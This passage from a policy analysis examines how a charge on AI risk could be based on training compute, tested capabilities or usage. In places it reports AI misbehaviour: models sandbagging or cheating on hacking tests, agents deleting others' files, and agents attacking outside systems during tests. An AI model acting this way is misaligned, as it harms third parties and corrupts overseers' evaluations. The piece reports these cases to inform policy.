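Using one factor for the whole industry would avoid that problem, but it would correct only the average and leave in place the roughly 40-fold differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, even between models from the same company. Officials could instead calculate each model's factor from its test scores, but the charge would then be based on measured ability, and they would have little need to count operations.

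According to Ho's review, distillation lets a developer match an existing model with less compute, but not surpass the best models with the same amount as before. A distilled model's apparent efficiency is therefore weak evidence of what the same methods would achieve in a larger run. Officials might want a separate factor for distilled models, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled.

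AI companies have used effective compute in their safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for them after every twofold increase. Anthropic's 2024 revision also called for tests after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, which could catch gains that the compute measure missed. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the twofold rule and tied its tests mainly to the release of new frontier models. Anthropic also published an estimate that post-training methods improve threefold a year, but Ho points out that the company called it informal and gave no reasoning. An informal estimate may be good enough for deciding when to run a test, but it would be much harder to defend in a dispute over a $2 billion bill.

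### Raising the rate on a schedule

Lawmakers could avoid measuring efficiency every year by writing a yearly increase in the rate per FLOP into the law. If the rate rises by a factor of *r* each year and efficiency by a factor of *g*, the charge on a fixed level of ability is multiplied by *r/g* each year, so any error in the schedule compounds. If the scheduled increase is threefold but efficiency improves tenfold, the $20 million charge falls to $540,000 after three years. If the scheduled increase is tenfold but efficiency improves threefold, it rises to $741 million.

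Even a perfectly chosen increase would sharply raise the charge on the largest runs. Suppose *r* and *g* are both 3, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year. The charge on a fixed ability stays at $20 million, but the leader's bill grows 15-fold a year and reaches $67.5 billion in the third year. That would be right only if the expected harm from the newest model also grew 15-fold a year. Scores on general tests rise much more slowly than compute, although a small rise in ability could sometimes cause a large rise in danger.

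A charge that rises with the square root of compute handles this better. To keep the charge for a given ability constant when *g* = 3, its rate needs to rise by only 73 percent a year, and the leader's bill reaches about $1.2 billion in the third year. Errors in estimating *g* also matter less. However, officials would need to record each model's total compute, because adding another 10^25 FLOP to a large model would incur a smaller extra charge than using it to train a new one.

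A scheduled increase would also raise the bill for developers whose methods hadn't improved. If language models became ten times more efficient and protein sequence models didn't, a tenfold rise in the rate would leave charges on language models unchanged and multiply charges on protein sequence models by ten. Lawmakers could set separate schedules for different fields, but they would need an efficiency estimate for each one.

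### Thresholds that follow the largest run

Erben and colleagues consider several options, including a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This suits their aim of examining only the most advanced models. A charge with such a threshold would erode faster, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for any given ability falls.

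Suppose the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and the charge threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold stays fixed and *g* = 3, other developers can match the model from that run without paying the charge after 2.1 years. If the threshold instead rises fivefold a year to keep pace with the largest run, they can do so after about ten months. At *g* = 10, the wait is one year with the fixed threshold and seven months with the rising one.

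Erben and colleagues also warn that developers couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when they finished a model, and that a leading company might time the announcement of a large run to move it. Under a charge, announcing a huge run could exempt that company's own smaller models.

Tying the threshold to efficiency instead would lower it. Erben and colleagues would do this only as a last resort, because regulators would suddenly have to deal with many old models that aren't dangerous. They mention a cutoff based on a model's development date as one way to avoid this. A charge on new training already has such a cutoff, since the government bills each run when it happens. But a lower threshold would still catch new models that use a lot of compute for harmless purposes.

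### Regular reviews

Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act allows the Act's compute threshold to be updated but doesn't set an automatic formula. Erben and colleagues propose reviews twice a year and a permanent expert body that follows the evidence between reviews and can act on a sudden breakthrough.

Reviews would keep errors from compounding for many years but wouldn't eliminate them. In six months, a flat charge on a fixed ability loses 42 percent of its value at *g* = 3, 68 percent at *g* = 10 and 87 percent at *g* = 60. Developers could also start large runs just before an expected increase. Because training takes months, developers might not know the final price for much of the run unless the government fixed the rate on the day the run began.

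Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. Regulators could do the same for the rate of a charge, which would be less rigid than a schedule in the law. But a legislature would have to let officials change a tax by a large factor every six months on the basis of disputed estimates, and few legislatures would want to do that.

### Reasons to let the charge fall

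Efficiency gains are a reason to lower thresholds or raise rates, but other factors favor the opposite. People may build defenses against an ability that was once dangerous, for instance by using AI to find and fix the software flaws that attackers exploit. Regulators also have limited staff. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because too many models would exceed 10^25. Their forecasts of how many would do so, for dates in 2025 and 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

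Staffing matters less for a charge, because billing a developer takes much less work than evaluating its model. Adaptation matters more, since it changes the harm the charge is supposed to reflect. If better defenses halve the expected harm from an ability each year and *g* = 3, the rate per FLOP should rise by 50 percent a year instead of 200 percent. Letting the charge erode would be exactly right if defenses improved as fast as training methods. At *g* = 10, defenses would have to remove 90 percent of the remaining harm every year. That may be possible for some cyberattacks but seems very unlikely for pandemics, where defenses depend on factories, hospitals and ventilation as well as software.

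### When a small cluster is enough

All these repairs assume that officials know who is training models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that to become less true as efficiency improves. Training a frontier model may now take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. If a dangerous model eventually needs only a small cluster, a very large number of developers could be liable for the charge, and those most likely to misuse a model would have the least reason to declare it. If a single consumer chip is enough, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

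Barnett considers a more drastic remedy, government restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. The proposal is part of a plan for an international halt to dangerous AI development, and Barnett acknowledges that it may be hard to enforce, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A government willing to restrict this research would probably want to prohibit the most dangerous training runs, not just charge for them.

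## Can a charge rest on what tests show a model can do?

To keep a compute-based charge up to date, officials have to estimate every year how much ability a given amount of training buys. They could skip that estimate and charge for the ability itself. The base would be a model's scores on capability evaluations in several dangerous areas, each with its own rate:

*charge = r₁ × biology + r₂ × cyberattack + r₃ × autonomous action + r₄ × AI research*

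Each score is a percentage, and each *r* is a price per percentage point. AI research is on the list because a model that is good at it could help its developer, or someone who steals the model, build more dangerous models.

Suppose the rate is $3 million a point for biology and $1 million a point for the other three areas. If a model scores 40 in biology and 80, 50 and 30 in the others, its developer owes $120 million, $80 million, $50 million and $30 million, or $280 million in all. If the developer removes biological material from the training data and the biology score falls to 10, the bill falls by $90 million. Under a compute charge, the same change would save the developer almost nothing.

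The bill also stays the same when training gets cheaper. A rival that reached the same four scores three years later with a fraction of the compute would still owe $280 million, whereas a flat compute charge would be lower. The bill for a distilled copy with the same scores would also be $280 million.

### From scores to dollars

The formula assumes that every point in an area adds the same expected harm. That is doubtful. If an attack fails whenever one step fails, the last ten points may matter more than the first fifty. Officials could replace each flat rate with a curve, but they have no record of past disasters to fit it to. The formula also treats the areas as separate. A model that is good at hacking needs a human operator if it loses track of long tasks, but could attack many targets unaided if it doesn't. Officials could account for this by adding a term proportional to the cyberattack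 score times the autonomy score.

Under the EU AI Act, a model can be classified as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them, so European researchers have worked on how to combine test scores to measure capability. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) took the scores of more than 30 models on four public tests and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that best captures how the models differ. Their formula multiplies each score, expressed between 0 and 1, by a weight: 2.60 for the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for the science test GPQA Diamond, 2.30 for a set of hard mathematics problems and 1.98 for a programming test. It then adds the results and subtracts 5.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.99,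 which they use as an example threshold.

This formula can rank models, but it would make a poor base for a charge. A model that gets half of every test right scores about −0.18, so a charge set at a rate times the score would pay its developer a subsidy. Zero is the average of the models in the sample, and a score of 2 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 1. The weights reflect how models differ and are unrelated to harm. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version in which the authority chooses the weights, which is closer to what a charge needs. But the four tests measure general ability, so officials would still have to replace them with tests of dangerous abilities.

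Adding the scores does have one clear advantage, which is that a low score for one ability doesn't reduce the charge for the others. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) consider arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. For scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, these means are 70, 52 and 30. The geometric and harmonic means make sense for testing whether a model is good at everything, but if a charge were based on them, a developer could pay less for three dangerous abilities by making the model bad at the fourth.

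### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with substantially more compute spent on later training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during that training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks, which is roughly what a capability charge is meant to encourage.

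Moonshot then measured how much the cuts reduced the model's hacking skills. In the test, the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks. The released model solved 81 percent, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

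At $1 million a point, the cuts would have saved Moonshot $9.5 million. It would still have owed $81 million for the released model's hacking ability, compared with $33.3 million for Kimi K3's. Under a compute charge, Moonshot would have paid for the extra training and received no credit for the cuts. Moonshot faced no charge of either kind. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that it made the cuts because it didn't want its open release to "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability. A charge on capability would give a less scrupulous developer a reason to make similar cuts.

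It is hard to say whether $9.5 million would be the right reward. If an attacker needs to break into only one of two programs and the two attempts are independent, the attacker would succeed 99 percent of the time with the uncut model and 96 percent with the released one, which is a small difference. But DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts took Kimi K3.1 Pro from above a rival open model to below it. The points above 85.7 would have given attackers something new, while those below it may have given them very little. A flat rate rewards the developer equally for removing points from either range.

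The cuts also may not last, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Someone with a collection of hacking material could restore some of the lost ability, so testers would have to try this themselves before giving the developer full credit.

### Before or after safeguards?

Moonshot removed ability from the model, but developers can also leave the ability in place and add safeguards meant to stop people from using it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block suspicious activity, and check who their customers are. Officials would have to decide whether to test a model with these safeguards on or off.

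Testers should switch off an open-weight model's safeguards, because people who download the model can run it without the developer's classifiers and can train away its refusals. Switching them off might have made little difference for Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers examined it, its safeguards didn't block the development of working attacks.

It is harder to decide how to test a model that stays on its developer's servers. If testers switch the safeguards off, the developer can lower its charge by removing abilities from the model but not by building a better classifier. It also pays for abilities that honest biologists and security teams use. If testers leave the safeguards on, a developer could owe very little for an extremely dangerous model behind a filter, even though a thief would get the model without the filter and the developer's own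 staff might use an unfiltered version.

Scores with the safeguards on also depend on how many times the testers try. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, puts the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards against biological misuse at 2.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed would be 77 percent for the first model and 96 percent for the second. The real figures are probably lower, since a trick that fails once tends to fail again. Getting past a safeguard also doesn't guarantee useful help.

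A reasonable compromise is to test both ways and weight the results by *q*, the chance that a dangerous user gets hold of the unprotected model:

*chargeable score = q × score without safeguards + (1 − q) × score with safeguards*

For an open-weight model, *q* is 1. The developer of a model that scores 80 without safeguards and 5 with them pays for 80 points if it publishes the parameters. If it keeps them on its servers and *q* is 0.2, it pays for 20. Better security that halves *q* would cut this to 12.5, and training that instead halves the score without safeguards to 40 would cut it to 12, so the developer has a reason to do both. The weakness is that officials would mostly have to guess *q*. They could assign one value to each level of security, but developers would then gain nothing from improvements too small to reach the next level.

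The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that testing without safeguards is practical even for a company's leading model. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute (AISI) tested it with the cyber classifiers turned off to see what the model would attempt when nothing intervened.

### How much luck affects the bill

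A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so part of any score is luck. Suppose a model would get 52 percent right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a test of 100 questions, its score will typically be about 5 points off. If a $100 million charge applies to scores of 50 percent or more, the model has a 31 percent chance of scoring below the threshold, in which case its developer owes nothing. With 1,000 questions, the chance is still 10 percent.

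Under a smooth schedule of $2 million a point, the same sampling error has much less effect on the bill. The correct bill is $104 million, and a typical error of 5 points changes it by $10 million. These errors also average out over many models.

Retakes make the step much worse. A developer that could run five equivalent tests and submit the lowest score would fall below the 50 percent line 84 percent of the time. Under the smooth schedule, doing this would save it about $12 million on average. The law should therefore count either the first result or the average of all results. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for most of their tests. This reduces the effect of chance variation in a model's answers, but if all three runs use the same questions, it doesn't reduce the effect of which questions happen to be on the test.

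Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer than 100 tasks, because each task can take hours. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a security company's study of hacking, used 23. With that many tasks, a score near 50 percent has a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

### Attempts, tools and time

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro got its result with up to three attempts at each task. A model with a 40 percent chance of solving each task per attempt would score 40 percent with one attempt, 78 percent with three and 92 percent with five. At $1 million a point, the charge for that model would be $40 million with one attempt and $92 million with five.

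The law would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time limit for each test. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the style of prompt and the number of runs for their question-and-answer tests. For longer tasks, they suggest basic tools for running commands and editing files. They don't look for each model's best performance, because they only need to compare models. For a charge, the government could make up for weak tests by raising the rate only if the tests understated every model in the same proportion. But some models gain far more than others from extra time and better tools, so their developers would still pay too little. Testers should put in about as much effort as a capable attacker would.

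Models would also have to be retested, because better tools and further training can improve them long after release. For a hosted model, the government could bill for the new score each year. A developer that has published its model's parameters can't withdraw the model or stop other people from improving it, so its first bill would need to include an estimate of those improvements.

### When every model gets full marks

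A capability charge doesn't erode as training gets cheaper, but it stops rising once models reach the top score on a test. AISI's most demanding cyber range, a mock corporate network for practising attacks, went from too hard to too easy within a few model releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. A charge based on this test would have gone from nothing to nearly the maximum between the first two models, and it couldn't rise any further after GPT-6.2 Astra, even if a later model were more dangerous.

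Hobbhahn and colleagues call a test saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they recommend replacing saturated tests every six months. Replacing a test is simple when it is used to classify models, but could accidentally cut a charge. If the same model scores 98 on the old test and 40 on a harder new one, a charge of $1 million a point falls from $98 million to $40 million. To prevent this, officials would have to run the same models on both tests and convert one scale into the other. They should also ignore a second recommendation, to raise the threshold as the best models improve, because this would exempt dangerous models, as a rising compute threshold does.

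### A bill that comes after training

A developer learns what it owes only after training, when the final test results arrive and the money for training is already spent. The charge can still influence training. A developer that expects to owe $90 million for biology can filter its data beforehand and test partly trained versions to see how the charge is growing. But Moonshot's unplanned hacking ability suggests that a developer won't always be able to predict the charge. A small company that had spent everything on training might be unable to pay.

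If the charge were due only when a model goes on sale, a developer could use a dangerous model internally without paying it. The charge should therefore at least be due when training ends. Even then, it would come too late for any harm the model does during training or testing.

### A reason to score low

AI developers normally want high test scores because they sell models, but a capability charge gives developers a reason to want low ones. A developer could lower its scores without inventing results by allowing one attempt where an attacker would make ten, giving the model clumsy tools, stopping the test early, or training the model to get the test questions wrong. Models can also underperform on purpose or recognise a test, so a low score doesn't prove low ability.

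Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a developer's reputation to limit this, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. That is plausible for science and programming, but few customers choose a model for its skill with biological weapons, so reputation gives little protection where the charge would need it most. Hacking is a partial exception because security companies pay for models that find software flaws.

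Comparing a model's dangerous abilities with its general ones might reveal some weak testing. A model that writes excellent software but can't find a security flaw looks suspicious. But it would look the same if its developer had carefully filtered the training data, so a mismatch could only be a reason to investigate.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. Kouremetis gave 22 models hacking tasks and checked how they had passed. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI also found cheating on cyber tasks in all five models it examined.

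At $1 million a point, cheating would add about $15 million to the average model's bill. Developers would be eager to point out the cheating, so in this case the charge would help make the scores more accurate. Officials would need a rule for what counts toward a score, because looking up an answer online shows no hacking skill, but breaking into the test system to read it arguably does. Somebody would also have to read the logs, since even Kouremetis's strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating only from 33 to 8.5 percent.

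### Testers, audits and penalties

The simplest protection is to have a public agency, or a company it chooses and pays, run the tests. If developers could pick their own testers, the most lenient testers would get the most business. The government could also presume that an untested model scores 100 in every area, so that refusing a test never saves the developer money.

Burden and colleagues want criteria that are easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but these aims conflict. If the questions are public, developers can check their bills but can also train models to fail them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. An agency could use both kinds. If a model gets 20 percent on 100 public questions and 45 percent on 100 equally hard private ones, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

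All this takes skilled staff, and Faivre and Cen point out that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts. They also see taxes as having an advantage because governments already know how to audit and enforce them, while many other AI rules rely on evaluation methods that are still immature. A capability charge loses much of this advantage because it relies on the same methods.

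To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues would start with a cheap general test and stop if the model scores below a cutoff, such as 65 percent on MMLU-Pro. This would spare most small developers further testing, but it could miss specialised models. Vanschoren (2025) warns in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model with mediocre general scores may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. Models trained on biological data should probably go straight to the biology tests.

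When developers run their own tests, officials can repeat some of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if the authority gets substantially better results with the methods a developer claims to have used, the authority's results should prevail. This correction wouldn't be enough for a charge, because a developer caught testing weakly would pay only what it already owed. Suppose weak testing hides $30 million of a charge and auditors catch one case in five. The fine in that case, on top of the unpaid charge, would have to exceed $120 million to outweigh the $30 million the developer keeps in each of the other four.

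Some abilities will come to light only after release. The government could charge for these from the date people could first use them, and add a fine only if methods known at the time of the original test would have revealed them. Developers that report such an ability themselves should pay less than those that wait for someone else to find it. Otherwise, developers would do better not to look. A tax agency could also pay outsiders who demonstrate an ability above a model's declared score. Gray Swan has already paid more than $1 million in prizes in public competitions to get past models' safeguards.

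### Equal ability, different behaviour

Two models with the same abilities can behave very differently. Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent might tamper with its scoring, defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using. In results published in December 2026, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

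GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model that completed every run on AISI's hardest cyber range. A charge based on results from that range would bill its developer the maximum and give no credit for the model's having the lowest rate of cheating. Vanschoren argues that high capability isn't the same as high risk, and would let the EU classify models by their harmful tendencies as well as their abilities.

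Behaviour matters more for some parts of the charge than for others. If the danger is an agent that ignores its limits, the developer of a model that cheats in most runs should pay more. But a model that follows instructions faithfully may be worse when a terrorist asks it for help, so an adjustment for cheating should apply to the autonomous-action term and not to the biology term.

The adjustment could be a discount. In the earlier example, the autonomous-action term was $50 million. The government might cut this term by up to half, taking off the full $25 million for a model that never cheats and less as the cheating rate rises. An untested model would pay the full $50 million, so its developer would want to submit it for testing. Developers already like to advertise that their models are well behaved, so the discount would strengthen an incentive they already have. But they might train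 models to behave well only on the test. Keeping the questions private would help, and Vanschoren also recommends red-teaming, in which experts search for failures that a fixed test would miss.

The right size for the discount is much less clear, because nobody knows how well cheating on office chores predicts a catastrophe. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks during security tests more often than the earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the same series, had the lowest cheating rate. Behaviour may have improved between the two Astra models, or the two tests may measure different things. Vanschoren thinks tests of whether people can keep control of a model are at an early stage, which is a good reason to keep any discount small for now.

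## Can a charge rest on how widely a model is used?

Suppose two models have the same abilities and behave equally well, but a thousand people use one and a hundred million use the other. Both developers would pay the same under a capability charge, even though far more people could misuse the popular model. The popular model's developer would pay more under a charge on deployment scale.

### The misuse formula

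For deliberate misuse, the expected harm from a model in a year is roughly

*H = N × a × s × L*

*N* is the number of users, *a* is the chance that a user attempts a serious attack with the model's help, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the loss if it succeeds. Some users do attempt such attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse.

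Suppose a model has 100 million users, one in ten million of them attempts an attack each year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each successful attack does $1 billion of damage. On average there would be ten attempts and 0.01 successes a year, so the expected annual harm would be $10 million, or 10 cents a user. With 50 million similar users, it would be $5 million, still 10 cents a user. In this example, the number of users meets the insurers' test of being proportional to expected loss.

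But the right rate depends on everything else in the formula. If a better classifier halves *s*, the rate should fall to 5 cents. If the model can't help with an attack at all, the rate should be zero, however popular it is. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes" in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is mainly about political, racial and cultural biases, which could gradually change a society's views if millions of people talk to the same model. They consider these harms less severe than the dangers of highly capable models, but almost certain to be happening already.

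A single per-user rate for all models would therefore charge mainly for popularity. Officials would need a different rate for each model, and they couldn't work out those rates by counting users.

### Where proportionality fails

The example assumes that attackers are a fixed fraction of users. But someone planning a biological attack probably cares more about how helpful a model is than how popular it is. Suppose five of the ten yearly attempts come from organized groups that would use the model even if it had few other users. With 1 million users instead of 100 million, there would be 5.05 attempts a year, and the expected harm would be about $5 million. At 10 cents a user, the developer would owe $100,000, or about 2 percent of the expected harm.

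Accidents don't depend much on the number of users either. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, can do damage that nobody asked for, so the risk depends on how much work agents do. A person who runs a thousand agents still counts as one user. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

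It matters less here that some disasters can happen only once. When the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one is 0.995 percent, almost exactly proportional to the expected number. The chance is far from proportional only when disaster is already likely. With two expected successes a year, it is 86 percent.

A charge on use also has an advantage when several developers offer equally dangerous models. If users split their time between two such models instead of using only one, the total number of tokens can stay the same, and so can the total token charge. Under a capability charge, both developers would pay in full.

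### Four ways to measure use

| Unit | Who holds the figures | What it misses | How a developer could lower it without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers and other companies that offer the model | How much each person uses it | Limit casual users or encourage shared accounts |
| Tokens | Developers and cloud companies | Differences in what models can do | Fit more text into each token |
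| Inference compute | Cloud companies and data-center owners | The danger of small, efficient models | Run the same work more efficiently |
| Revenue | Developers and tax authorities | Free and internal use | Bundle the model with other products |

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an AI-written article. If such readers counted, nearly every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model.

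One proposal is that companies report how many registered users send a model more than a set number of requests each month. Services without registration would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person can use several. The threshold should be high enough to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Most companies probably have these figures already.

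Counting users is harder when other software uses a model through an API, a connection that lets programs send requests directly. For example, the developer may see a single customer, an airline, whose chatbot serves three million passengers. Röttger and colleagues warn that API figures alone would undercount users, sometimes substantially, and that the size of the error is hard to estimate. They propose that the airline also report its chatbot's users, and they expect the resulting double counting to be negligible.

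A developer's bill would then depend on figures from many other companies. Röttger and colleagues expect that hundreds of companies would have to report if the duty started at a few thousand users. If the developer passed the charge on to those companies, they would have a reason to undercount.

Officials can't easily replace these reports with public information. Downloads and online mentions don't show how many people use a model in a given month, and survey respondents often don't know which version they are using.

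A user count is also easy to reduce. If only accounts that made at least ten requests a month counted as users, a developer could limit each free account to nine. It could also close the accounts of casual users and keep customers who run agents all day, although the casual users probably add much less risk.

Tokens are a better measure of how much work a model does, but developers partly control how much text counts as a token. Their software divides text in different ways, so the same sentence can produce different token counts in different models. Under a per-token charge, a developer that fits 20 percent more text into each token would pay 17 percent less for the same conversations.

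A charge based on inference compute depends on the model's size as well as how much it is used. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10^14 operations from a model with 400 billion active parameters, but only a tenth as many from one with 40 billion. The larger model would therefore be charged more for an answer of the same length, which is an advantage if it is more dangerous but a disadvantage if the smaller model is equally dangerous.

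Cloud companies could help check the total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the companies that provide computing for training also provide it for running models. But inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, often sent by software, and recording individual requests raises serious privacy problems. A charge would need only monthly totals, which are less sensitive.

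Officials couldn't reliably estimate use from chip speed alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the connections between chips also affect how much work a data center can do, so an estimate based only on operations per second would have missed much of the growth.

Revenue is the easiest of the four to audit, but it changes with price as well as use. If a developer halves its price and sells twice as many tokens, its revenue stays the same. A company could also sell a model as part of an office suite and attribute most of the price to the other software. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to put their AI business in a separate subsidiary, though officials would still have to check the prices the subsidiary charged its parent company.

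### What a token tax could contribute

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax to replace government revenue lost to automation. The tax would be a percentage of the price of tokens, so at 10 percent, a customer who bought $1 worth would pay another 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the tokens.

The tax would exempt business use, as would the token taxes that Korinek and Lockwood favor, but a risk charge should cover it. The tax would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, although a small company can cause a disaster too. The proposed audits are more useful.

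Irwin and colleagues consider how a developer might underreport its tokens. It might claim to have split the text into fewer tokens than it did, leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it declares. They propose that the company operating the computers keep its own token records and compare them with the developer's declaration.

If this check failed, officials would use a norm, the average number of tokens per request for that type of model. Suppose a developer reports 2 trillion tokens for 10 billion requests, or 200 per request, but the norm is 500. Officials could charge it for 5 trillion tokens. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model and the software that runs it.

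This would be hard to do now. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems with the outside checks or the norms, so officials would need full access. The checks would also be weaker where a developer owns its data centers, because Irwin and colleagues would impose the same record-keeping duties on the combined company, which would then be checking itself.

Customers' invoices provide a simpler check on paid use. A developer that billed customers for 5 trillion tokens would struggle to justify declaring 2 trillion. But free and internal use produce no invoices, so norms could be especially helpful there. Officials could estimate internal use from a developer's chips and charge for that amount unless the developer proved it used less.

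### Cheaper inference changes the bill

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given level of performance fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still fell about threefold a year. They attribute this remaining fall to algorithms that need fewer operations for the same work.

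Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that prices have fallen even faster, 13-fold a year since 2023 across five tests. The two studies use different tests and periods, but both imply that a charge on revenue would quickly shrink for the same work.

The table shows how each charge changes if the price falls tenfold each year, the operations needed fall threefold, and the number of tokens stays the same. Each charge starts at $100 for a fixed amount of work.

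| Base | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| Inference compute | $100 | $33 | $11 |
| Tokens | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Irwin and colleagues argue for taxing tokens instead of operations partly on the grounds that if a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, an operations tax halves while a token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed amount per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so their tax would fall whenever the price did.

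*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. A 10 percent tax would have fallen from 3 cents a question to 0.004 cents.

A charge on revenue might also shrink fastest for the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band.

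A fixed charge per token causes a different problem, because it grows relative to the price as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10. If the price for the same quality falls to 10 cents, the charge is ten times the price. Customers would then have a strong reason to run an open-weight model on their own computers, where officials are unlikely to count the tokens. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are becoming so cheap to run at any given level of performance. A fixed token charge would take away some of that price advantage.

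Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. A charge per token rises with the extra reasoning but not with the extra size, while a charge per operation rises with both. Some increase in the charge may be justified, since extra reasoning can make a model more capable.

### Harm without customers

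In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal hacking test when about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the models involved was available only inside OpenAI.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It regularly runs tests of this kind before releasing a model. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another incident involved an internal research model.

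Test runs like these have no customers and bring in no revenue. A complete token count would include them, but they would add very little to the bill. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If each run had used 50 million tokens, the charge for all seven at $1 per million would have been $350.

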